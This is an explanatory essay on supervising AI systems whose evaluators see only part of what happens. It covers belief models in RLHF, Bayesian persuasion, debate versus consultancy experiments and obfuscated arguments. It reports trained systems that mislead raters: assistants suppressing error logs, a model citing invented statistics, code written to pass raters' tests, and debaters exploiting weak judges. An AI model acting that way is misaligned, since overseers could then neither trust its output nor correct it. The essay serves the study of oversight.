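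A developer with no account of the evaluator's beliefs would have two misses, one rated 0.8 and the other 0.1. If the reward model doesn't use the camera angle as an input, it will score a miss at about 0.45. If it does, it will score a miss filmed from the front eight times as high as one filmed from the side, and training will push the robot to look good on the front camera. In either case, the developer learns nothing about grasps from the ratings.

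Real tasks have far more than two possibilities, and nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of states. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, properties she cares about, which a behaviour can have to varying degrees. Two examples are "the hand holds the ball" and "this code has a security hole". The value of a behaviour is the strength of each feature multiplied by how much she likes that feature, added up over all the features. Her feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths she *believes* are there.

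A *belief model*, in their definition, has four parts:

- the list of features;
- a rule for how strongly each behaviour really has each feature (Λ);
- a rule for how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, given what she saw (E);
- any known limits on the values she might assign (V).

A developer who knows the belief model and all her feedback may still be unable to tell some value functions apart. The *ambiguity* is what remains open, and Lang and Forré show that it equals

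Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E is the set of changes to her values that would leave all her ratings unchanged. Applying Λ to the changes that V permits gives their effect on the value of real behaviour. If they have no effect, the model is *complete*, and her feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour. Completeness is guaranteed if the true features of any possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the clips. For the robot hand, the front camera alone doesn't meet this condition, but the two cameras together do.

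### Faults that the evaluator never notices

Completeness requires much less than an evaluator who is always right, as another of Lang and Forré's examples shows. A reviewer rates pieces of code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid piece contains a security hole that she doesn't notice, and she doesn't believe any of the others has one. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated security holes, didn't care about them, or loved them, so the developer could end up with a value function that rewards them.

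Suppose she also reviews a piece of code with the same features as the first, but this time she notices the hole. She believes the two pieces differ only in that one has a hole, so the developer can subtract one rating from the other to learn how much she minds it. Her mistake about the first piece does no harm as long as the developer knows she made it.

The reviewer in this example had all the code in front of her but lacked the skill to notice everything in it. The same equations apply to someone who can't follow a proof. In either case, the evaluator must at least sometimes believe she has found each kind of fault that matters. If no reviewer can recognise a new kind of security hole, no belief model can recover how bad reviewers would think it was.

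Lang and colleagues tested a version of the idea on their two installation tasks, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. They tried two levels of suspicion for each task. Standard RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of the four settings, while a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. On the NumPy task, standard RLHF produced a policy that skipped the installation when the evaluator assumed silence meant success, and one that turned on detailed logging when she didn't. The belief-aware method produced a policy that installed the library with normal logging in both cases.

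The remaining failure was in the CUDA task, where the belief-aware method still learned to suppress errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the values the evaluator places on the two cases. It is therefore compatible with an evaluator who strongly likes suppressed errors. Some ambiguity also remained in the other CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which a value function fits the feedback perfectly but leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would. Even a developer with an exactly correct belief model therefore has to check for ambiguity before training on the result.

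### Beliefs about what the system will do next

An evaluator may also judge a clip by what she expects the system to do after the clip ends, whereas in all the examples above the hidden part had already happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer a clip of the cliff road. But if the car turns out to be clumsy, training on her preference will have taught it to drive where it is likely to fall off.

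Some earlier theories assumed that raters judge each action as if the system will behave perfectly afterwards. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, they judge it by what they think the system will in fact do. The ideal beliefs for a rater, on this account, are those whose resulting preferences would train the best system attainable from the available clips. If she misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained system's expected return falls short of that best system's by at most

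δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times her error. The proof assumes that her preferences contain no random noise, and that the system learns a separate choice for every situation, as no large neural network does. A related result in the same paper shows that errors about situations the system seldom reaches cost less.

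The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal and some cliff squares. Four agents each took random steps at a different fixed rate (0%, 10%, 30% or 50%), and a simulated rater assumed one of those four rates. Three of the agents did best when the rater assumed the correct rate. The agent with 10% random steps did best when the rater assumed 0%, with an average return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 when she assumed 10%.

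Performance didn't fall steadily as the rater's error grew. The agent that made no random steps scored 7.92 with a rater who knew this, 1.71 with one who assumed 30% of its steps were random, and 3.47 with one who assumed 50%. The agent that made 30% random steps scored higher with a rater who had the correct belief, but the error margins overlapped. The results support the claim that raters shouldn't always assume perfect behaviour, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a more accurate belief is always better.

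To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to compare clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only answers given with the highest confidence.

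People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If each person in the crash group were paired with each person in the safe group, the share of pairs in which the crash viewer preferred more caution would be 31 percentage points higher than the share in which the safe viewer did. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

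Participants who saw a video also wrote about the skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated how safe the car sounded in these comments, and the ratings were lower in the crash group. Dandekar and colleagues take this as evidence that the videos changed people's beliefs about this particular car, which then changed their preferences. That is plausible, but a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. A video of a different car crashing would have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers also discarded more than 40% of participants and all the less confident answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary labelling work is uncertain.

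Still, two people in the study could make the same choice for different reasons. One might prefer the overtaking clip because she thinks the car is skilled, and the other because he doesn't mind the risk. If the car is unskilled, only her preference is based on a mistake. Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting such mistakes before collecting preferences, by telling raters about the system's known limits or showing them how it currently behaves. They warn that developers could use the same method to manipulate raters, for instance by hiding failures, and say the clips should be a representative sample of what the system does.

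### Knowing what an evaluator believes

The obvious objection to belief models is that nobody can write one down for a real person. Evaluators differ, and they could rarely list all the features they care about. Their beliefs may also shift as they work, if one short video can change how people judge a car. Lang and colleagues concede most of this. Both theoretical papers offer the partial answer that a developer's model of an evaluator's beliefs can be imperfect in some ways and still be useful.

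Lang and colleagues proved that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. In the robot hand example, the size of the errors depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ between the two clips. Suppose the developer thinks the front camera made the evaluator 90% sure of a grasp, when she was 80% sure. Solving the two equations again gives 0.89 for a grasp and 0.01 for a miss, which is nearly right. But if the second clip had looked much like the first, so that she thought a grasp 70% likely and rated it 0.7, the same mistake would give 0.85 for a grasp and 0.35 for a miss.

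If the developer instead thought that she was only 65% sure about the first clip, the answer would be 0.1 for a grasp and 2.1 for a miss, and training would teach the robot to miss. With only two possible outcomes, the inferred difference in value is

g − m = (difference between the ratings) / (difference between the believed chances of a grasp)

To rank the clips correctly, the developer therefore only needs to know which one looked more like a grasp to the evaluator. This is much easier to find out than the exact percentages. It also makes clips that look clearly different to the evaluator more useful than many clips that look alike. The problem is harder with many features, because the developer has to separate them all at once.

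Lang and Forré relax the requirement differently. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other can. A developer whose model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model will infer the right values without knowing that true model. In their example, a hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator watches from below and can't see vertical positions. She cares only about how the hand is placed relative to the button, which reduces sixteen arrangements to three. The developer's model can keep all sixteen and still cover hers.

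A more flexible model may also leave more about the reward undetermined. On the grid, a bonus for pressing the button's control with the hand in one wrong place, and an equal penalty for pressing it with the hand in the mirror-image place, would cancel out in everything the evaluator sees. The developer can rule this out by assuming that mirror-image arrangements are equally good and that only pressing can earn a reward, which makes the model complete.

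### Using a model's internal features

Lang and Forré suggest finding a covering model in practice by using a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers. Research on language models suggests that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. If that holds for every feature the evaluator cares about, the developer doesn't have to list those features.

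The developer gives the foundation model only what the evaluator saw, and fits a weight to each of the model's internal numbers so that the weighted sum predicts her rating. The developer then gives the model the full record of what the system did and applies the same weights. In the robot hand example, the front-camera video should produce internal numbers that represent "probably a grasp", and the weights are fitted so that those numbers predict her rating of 0.8. The full record includes the positions of the hand and the ball, so it should produce numbers that represent "a miss", and the same weights should give it a low value.

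This works only if the foundation model represents the video in the same mistaken way as the evaluator. If it detects a shadow that she overlooked, its internal numbers will already represent a miss when the developer fits the weights. The fitted weights will then attach her 0.8 to missing, which is the original mistake. Lang and Forré call this part of their proposal the most speculative.

They suggest starting with tasks where the missing information is absent from what the evaluator saw, so a more capable observer has no advantage. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that while the developer fits the reward model to the evaluator's feedback, the model receives only what she saw. This would be fairly easy to try. For other tasks, they suggest telling the foundation model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version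 of it.

There are reasons to doubt each of these. Lang and Forré cite evidence that a model's internal numbers can sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when the model outputs it, so a model might give a mistaken person's answer while its internal numbers still track the truth. An earlier version of the model would make more mistakes, but not necessarily the evaluator's mistakes. But they also cite work in which a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed internal numbers that also predicted their brain activity, so some imitation of human understanding may be possible.

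Lang and Forré ran no experiments on the proposal. They suggest trying it first on simulated evaluators with known beliefs and comparing it with standard RLHF. Experimenters could then vary how much the evaluator sees and check whether performance falls when the theory predicts more ambiguity. Lang and colleagues' installation tests are encouraging for the general idea, but in those tests the researchers supplied the evaluator's beliefs themselves, whereas the proposal needs the foundation model to supply them.

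The proposal also needs a reliable account of what happened. A simulator can supply the exact positions of a hand and a ball, but nothing comparable exists for a long proof that nobody can check. Lang and Forré assume that the foundation model is capable enough to represent the truth in such cases. The developer would then rely on the evaluator to judge what is good and on the foundation model to represent what happened. If that representation is wrong, training will again reward the wrong behaviour, and the evaluator will be unable to notice.

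For the same reason, a model of the evaluator's beliefs is more useful in training than in oversight. It can help a developer work out that she values grasping, but someone deciding whether to release the robot needs to know whether it actually grasps. Her approval based on the front camera is weak evidence of that, even if her beliefs are well understood. A second camera would provide much better evidence.

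A developer could also ask the evaluator to say, with each rating, how sure she is that the hand is holding the ball. Her answers would supply the 80% and the 10% directly, and rough answers would be enough if they ranked the clips correctly. This would work only for features the developer thought to ask about, so it wouldn't have helped with the security hole the reviewer didn't notice. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. The expensive ratings could also show the developer which kinds of clip mislead the evaluator.

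## Verdicts reached after hearing one advocate or two

The robot's evaluator saw only part of what happened because of the camera's position. Often, though, a person or system selects what an evaluator sees, and the selection rule affects what the evidence means, even if every item is genuine.

The Monty Hall problem shows this with three doors. A car is equally likely to be behind any of them. A contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 3, which has no car behind it, and the contestant can then keep door 1 or switch to door 2. If the host knows where the car is and always opens an unchosen door without it, switching wins two times out of three. *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2005) compares this host with one who slips on a banana peel and knocks door 3 open by accident. The contestant sees the same open door with no car behind it, but switching wins half the time.

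The difference comes from how likely each host was to open door 3, depending on where the car is. If the car is behind door 1, the knowing host could open either of the others, so he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2. The clumsy host was equally likely to fall against door 3 and reveal no car in either case, so his accident doesn't favour either door.

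Rosenthal's third host is tired and opens the lowest-numbered door he can. If he opens door 3, he must have been avoiding door 2, so switching is certain to win. When the same door is opened, the contestant's chance of winning by switching can be 50%, 67% or 100%, depending on the host's rule.

### The prosecutor's choice of investigation

The game-show host has no stake in the contestant's decision. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much someone with a stake can gain by choosing what evidence to gather. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must report the full results honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he investigated.

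The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, since each defendant is probably innocent, and would convict the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a cruder test that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% for each of these 60 people and convicts them all, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

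She has not reasoned badly. Her beliefs average out to the true rate, as Bayes's rule requires:

(60% × 50%) + (40% × 0%) = 30%

The prosecutor controls how those beliefs are spread around the average, which the rule doesn't restrict. He raises the judge's belief in guilt just to the threshold for conviction in as many cases as possible. His investigation doesn't help the judge, who decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number she would get right by acquitting everybody without looking at any evidence.

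Her acquittals are much stronger evidence than her convictions for anyone else who relies on them. An acquittal is conclusive because the test never clears a guilty defendant, while a conviction has a likelihood ratio of only 7/3 because the test also implicates three-sevenths of the innocent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor works out in advance which test will win the most convictions. A prosecutor who learned by trial and error, with convictions as his reward, would be pushed towards the same test. For example, he might start with a perfect investigation and make it gradually cruder whenever that won more convictions, while the judge always knew how crude the current test was.

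| Innocent defendants whom the test implicates | Defendants convicted | Convicted defendants who are guilty | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% | 68% | 86% |
| 43% (three in seven) | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | None | – | 70% |

The prosecutor's reward doubles as the judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. He can't gain more than that, because she knows his methods and would stop convicting anyone if he went further. If she kept believing that the investigation was perfect, he would learn to implicate every defendant, and she would convict all 100, of whom only 30 are guilty.

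The judge could also protect herself by raising her standard and convicting only when guilt was at least 90% likely. The prosecutor's best test would then lead to about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and only about three of those convicted would be innocent. This would make his interests nearly the same as hers without changing what he wants.

The route also affects what an outsider can infer from the verdicts. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) gives the example of a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If a zealous predecessor won each conviction by the method above, guilty defendants made up half of the convicted and none of the acquitted, or 20% of all defendants. If every investigation had been perfect, 40% of defendants would have been guilty. A developer who knows only that raters approve 40% of a system's answers has the same difficulty working out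 how many are good.

### When a second advocate helps

A defence lawyer who could order her own tests would defeat the prosecutor's plan. She would retest the 60 implicated defendants with a more precise test, which would free the 30 who are innocent. The judge would otherwise convict all 60, so she would lose nothing by retesting them.

Economists have also studied advocates who already have the facts and can hide them but can't fake them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition between such advocates is unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated and well informed. Suppose a judge knows that the prosecutor has a DNA test result and would present it if it helped his case. If he doesn't mention it, she can infer that it helps the defendant, even without a defence lawyer to tell her.

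A judge who has never heard of the test can't draw this inference. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition alone is generally not enough to help an unsophisticated or ill-informed decision-maker, but it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A defence lawyer who also has the DNA result will then present it whenever the prosecutor would rather not. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition for full disclosure, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known and can prove it.

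They also show how competition can leave people with less information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of all patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy one only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company can publish conclusive results about its own drug or publish nothing. If both publish, each sells to 34% of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, because patients in the first half buy the rival's drug when they learn that the published one won't work for them. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies could agree on a policy, both would publish.

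The result changes if each company can also publish findings about its rival's drug, since each then has a reason to do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reduce disclosure, whatever the parties want, only if each party could by itself reveal as much as all of them together.

Their model assumes that producing information is free and that nobody can drown out useful evidence with useless messages. Neither assumption is safe in practice. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose, and an additional advocate can leave the audience worse off.

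### Two models and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using opposed advocates to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *debate*, two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks a winner. Developers would train the models to win. The hope is that lying will lose because the opponent will expose it. This requires lies to be harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

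Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single advocate assigned to argue for the correct answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst-case version of RLHF, where one person also has to assess a system that may know more than they do. The judge in a consultancy knows that the advocate may be lying, but no opposing advocate points out where.

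Michael and colleagues recruited people as advocates because the language models of the time weren't skilled enough. Most were students from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advocates had read and the judge had not. Advocates could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge reported a probability for each answer and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round.

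Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, although consultants quoted more of the story per round. It seems that judges could trust a claim more, and needed less direct evidence for it, when an informed opponent had not disputed it.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. A judge's agreement with a consultant was then evidence of only 2.2 to 1 for the consultant's answer, while her disagreement was evidence of 5 to 1 against it. The overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, as with the juror who sometimes tossed a coin. After a debate, a verdict for either answer was evidence of about 5 to 1 in that answer's favor.

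The researchers also read through the cases that ended in wrong verdicts. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Greater skill among advocates should make the consultancy problem worse and the debate problem better, though it would presumably also make dishonest debaters more effective.

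When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They did better when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because its deception was easy to spot. Judges who hear only one advocate are fairly reliable when that advocate is bad at deceiving them, but a system that developers reward for convincing people is unlikely to stay bad at it.

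### More persuasive advocates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested what happens as advocates become more persuasive, using the same kind of reading questions with language models as the advocates. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one it predicted would best convince a judge. Neither step required knowing the correct answer. The largest setting, 16 versions per argument, was a mild form of training on the judge's approval.

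As the consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the debaters defending the truth more, and the judges became more accurate.

With the most persuasive advocates, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% with no help. For judges that were themselves language models, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

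In both studies, the judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story. A quotation can prove a point about a story, but it doesn't help much when the judge is worse at mathematics than the advocates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged.

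Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone when the advocates had no text hidden from the judge to quote. Kenton and colleagues suggest that consultancy is a weak baseline, since a consultant made to argue for the wrong answer half the time is less useful than an ordinary assistant.

They therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for. Judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not, so their approval added no information about which of its choices were right. Training on that approval would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, judges rejected correct choices slightly more often and incorrect choices much more often.

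It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from argument between the advocates and how much from hearing a case for each answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the strongest baseline in a 2024 study was "double consultancy", in which the judge hears two consultants who never respond to each other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which most people already have opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

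Hearing a single advocate (consultancy) reduced accuracy among people who held mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%, a drop the averages don't show. When the consultant disagreed with their initial view, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, so a developer could not rely on their confidence to identify the better verdicts.

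Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with much stronger advocates. They recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. A participant who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research, whereas it restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief of this kind. Each participant judged only one case, so that one debate could not influence another.

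Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant but probably exaggerates how much people learned. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that made people less sure of their first answer would have improved their score. They ended less than eight points above guessing. The researchers asked another group about a different claim on the same topic after the debate, and accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

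People's confidence after hearing both sides helped predict their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read a debate and kept only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, though only slightly more than a quarter of the verdicts remained. A developer who can't tell exactly how a judge was persuaded can still use her stated confidence as a signal, provided she has heard an opposing case.

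Results were much less consistent when language models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from debate, since half of what it reads is a skilled argument for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

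When the researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a belief about the topic in advance, debate mostly reinforced it. Accuracy rose slightly, to 93%, if the belief was true and fell to 8% if it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% for a true belief and rising from 11% to 21% for a false one. So two advocates may keep a judge from being talked out of a true belief without helping it correct a false one. Not every model behaved this way; Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its false beliefs after debates, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

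These differences matter because training requires so many verdicts that developers who train on debates would mostly have to use models as judges. The evidence that debate helps human judges is now fairly good, but it doesn't establish that debate helps model judges.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All these experiments used questions that one could settle in a few hundred words. For harder questions, theorists have proposed *recursive debate*. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it, and the opponent picks the one it thinks is false. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check. The judge examines only this small part of what may be an enormous argument.

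This depends on the opponent being able to find the weak point, which an *obfuscated argument* prevents. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater that splits its claim into many parts, exactly one of which is false. The split is made so that neither side can feasibly work out which one. With 100 parts, the honest opponent may have good reason to think something is wrong, but if it has to choose one part to attack, it has only a 1% chance of choosing the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge checks a true claim and concludes that the argument is sound.

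The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so it isn't hiding anything that questioning could reveal. The judge's verdict is reasonable given what she has seen, but she would reach the same verdict about a sound argument in 100 parts, so her approval is almost no evidence that either argument is sound.

In prover-estimator debate, the *prover* still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In this example, it could give every part a probability of 99%. If the parts were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument would no longer establish its conclusion. To win, the prover has to pick out a part for which the estimate is badly wrong, and the debate continues with that part. But the prover can't find the flaw either. No computation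 it can carry out distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the truth, so it doesn't know which part to challenge. The difficulty of locating the flaw used to protect a dishonest prover, but here it stops the prover from defending its argument.

The method has a drawback, because the estimator could also give 99% to every part of a sound argument. An honest prover can then win only with an argument whose conclusion survives small doubts about its parts, and the proof assumes that one is available. A long mathematical proof in which every step is essential doesn't obviously qualify. The judge therefore no longer accepts arguments that would fail if a single unidentified step were wrong, including some correct ones.

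Real judges also differ from the judges in these theorems because they can get even the small questions left at the end of a debate wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal work on debate usually treats the human's judgements as defining the right answers to those questions. The paper's own guarantees, which are for a person questioning a single model, therefore depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both error rates have to be estimated for each use.

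In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the experiments with the NYU debaters, Bowman (2023) takes a more modest position. He wants judges to choose a side only when they have a fully satisfactory reason to, and otherwise to leave the question at 50–50, even if one debater clearly argued better. Like the judge who convicts only at 90%, such judges would leave many questions unsettled in return for fewer wrong verdicts. He accepts that this won't help if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He also worries about blind spots that no amount of training would remove. Even after months of practice, judges in the project confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

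### Fooling the judge or doing the work

Alignment researchers disagree about whether careful evaluation can make honest work the easier way to win approval. Suppose developers ask a system for a ten-page plan to make a more advanced system safe, and reward it if human evaluators approve. Optimists accept that if the evaluators only glance at the plan, fooling them is easier than writing a good one. They expect this to change as the evaluation gets longer and equally well-informed critics look for flaws, because a bad plan then has to survive many more objections.

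Sceptics reply that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would convince the evaluators would also be good plans, since being good is a demanding extra condition. A system that searches for convincing documents should therefore nearly always find a bad one. Optimists object that this counting argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to plans written by people and to any evaluators who were less than perfect, however skilled, even though skill obviously makes a difference.

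The sceptics answer that it matters how the plan was produced. A person who writes a plan can examine her own thinking, which gives her grounds for trusting the plan beyond how it reads. She can also show her reasoning to colleagues, and a person would find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that it can invent reasoning they can follow more easily than it can actually reason that way.

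Some of the disagreement is about how good the evaluators have to be. They need to reject almost every bad plan, but they can reject many good ones too, because the system can always write more. Some researchers doubt that people could meet this standard unaided, but think they could with help from AI critics.

The experiments suggest that having an opposing advocate matters more than the length of the exchange. Consultancies in the NYU study were longer than debates and produced worse verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues found that extra turns made little difference. Khan and colleagues' results support the optimists more directly, since greater persuasive skill helped the honest side more, but only on questions that a quotation could help to settle. There is also evidence that the advantage shrinks as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises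 a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best against an opponent of a given relative strength, but every method failed more often as the overseen system became stronger.

Most of these experiments didn't train the debaters, so they can't show what a system would learn after thousands of verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their students might have missed winning dishonest strategies or given up on them too early. Researchers have since begun to train models on debates, and Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. In one, debaters rewarded according to a weaker judge model's verdicts became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained with debate exploited the reward less than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI model's feedback.

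## Approval gained by persuasion

Few of the debate experiments trained their advocates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, with no opponent, on rewards that imitated human approval. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure separately how often people approved the model's work and how often that work was right.

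In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to judge, too little time to read its roughly 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words). In the second task, the model wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers didn't tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

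The researchers needed a cheap substitute for human approval to train on. For question answering, they trained two reward models, a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming. In a pilot, their raters had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

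After training, raters approved more of the model's answers in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
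| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The last column also limits how strongly an approval can indicate that a program is correct. Even if the students had approved every correct program, the likelihood ratio of an approval would have been at most about 3.4 before training (1/0.296) and 2.1 afterwards.

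Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model often made its errors easy to spot, for instance by starting to defend one answer and ending by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, which made the students rely more on tests, and some of those programs passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its clearer layout let raters find the error.

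Only the first group of raters was persuaded in the ordinary sense. The students had checked the programs, which is normally a better way to judge them than trusting an explanation, but training had rewarded the model for passing tests much like theirs.

The researchers also trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test in the benchmark. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose while approval rose only slightly or fell, and accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone. But the correctness reward did not encourage the question-answering model to explain itself well, and raters often marked its answers "unsure".

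### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind the study. They found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and concluded that these may explain much of the result. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their post for ICLR Blogposts, they say they don't question the general point that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

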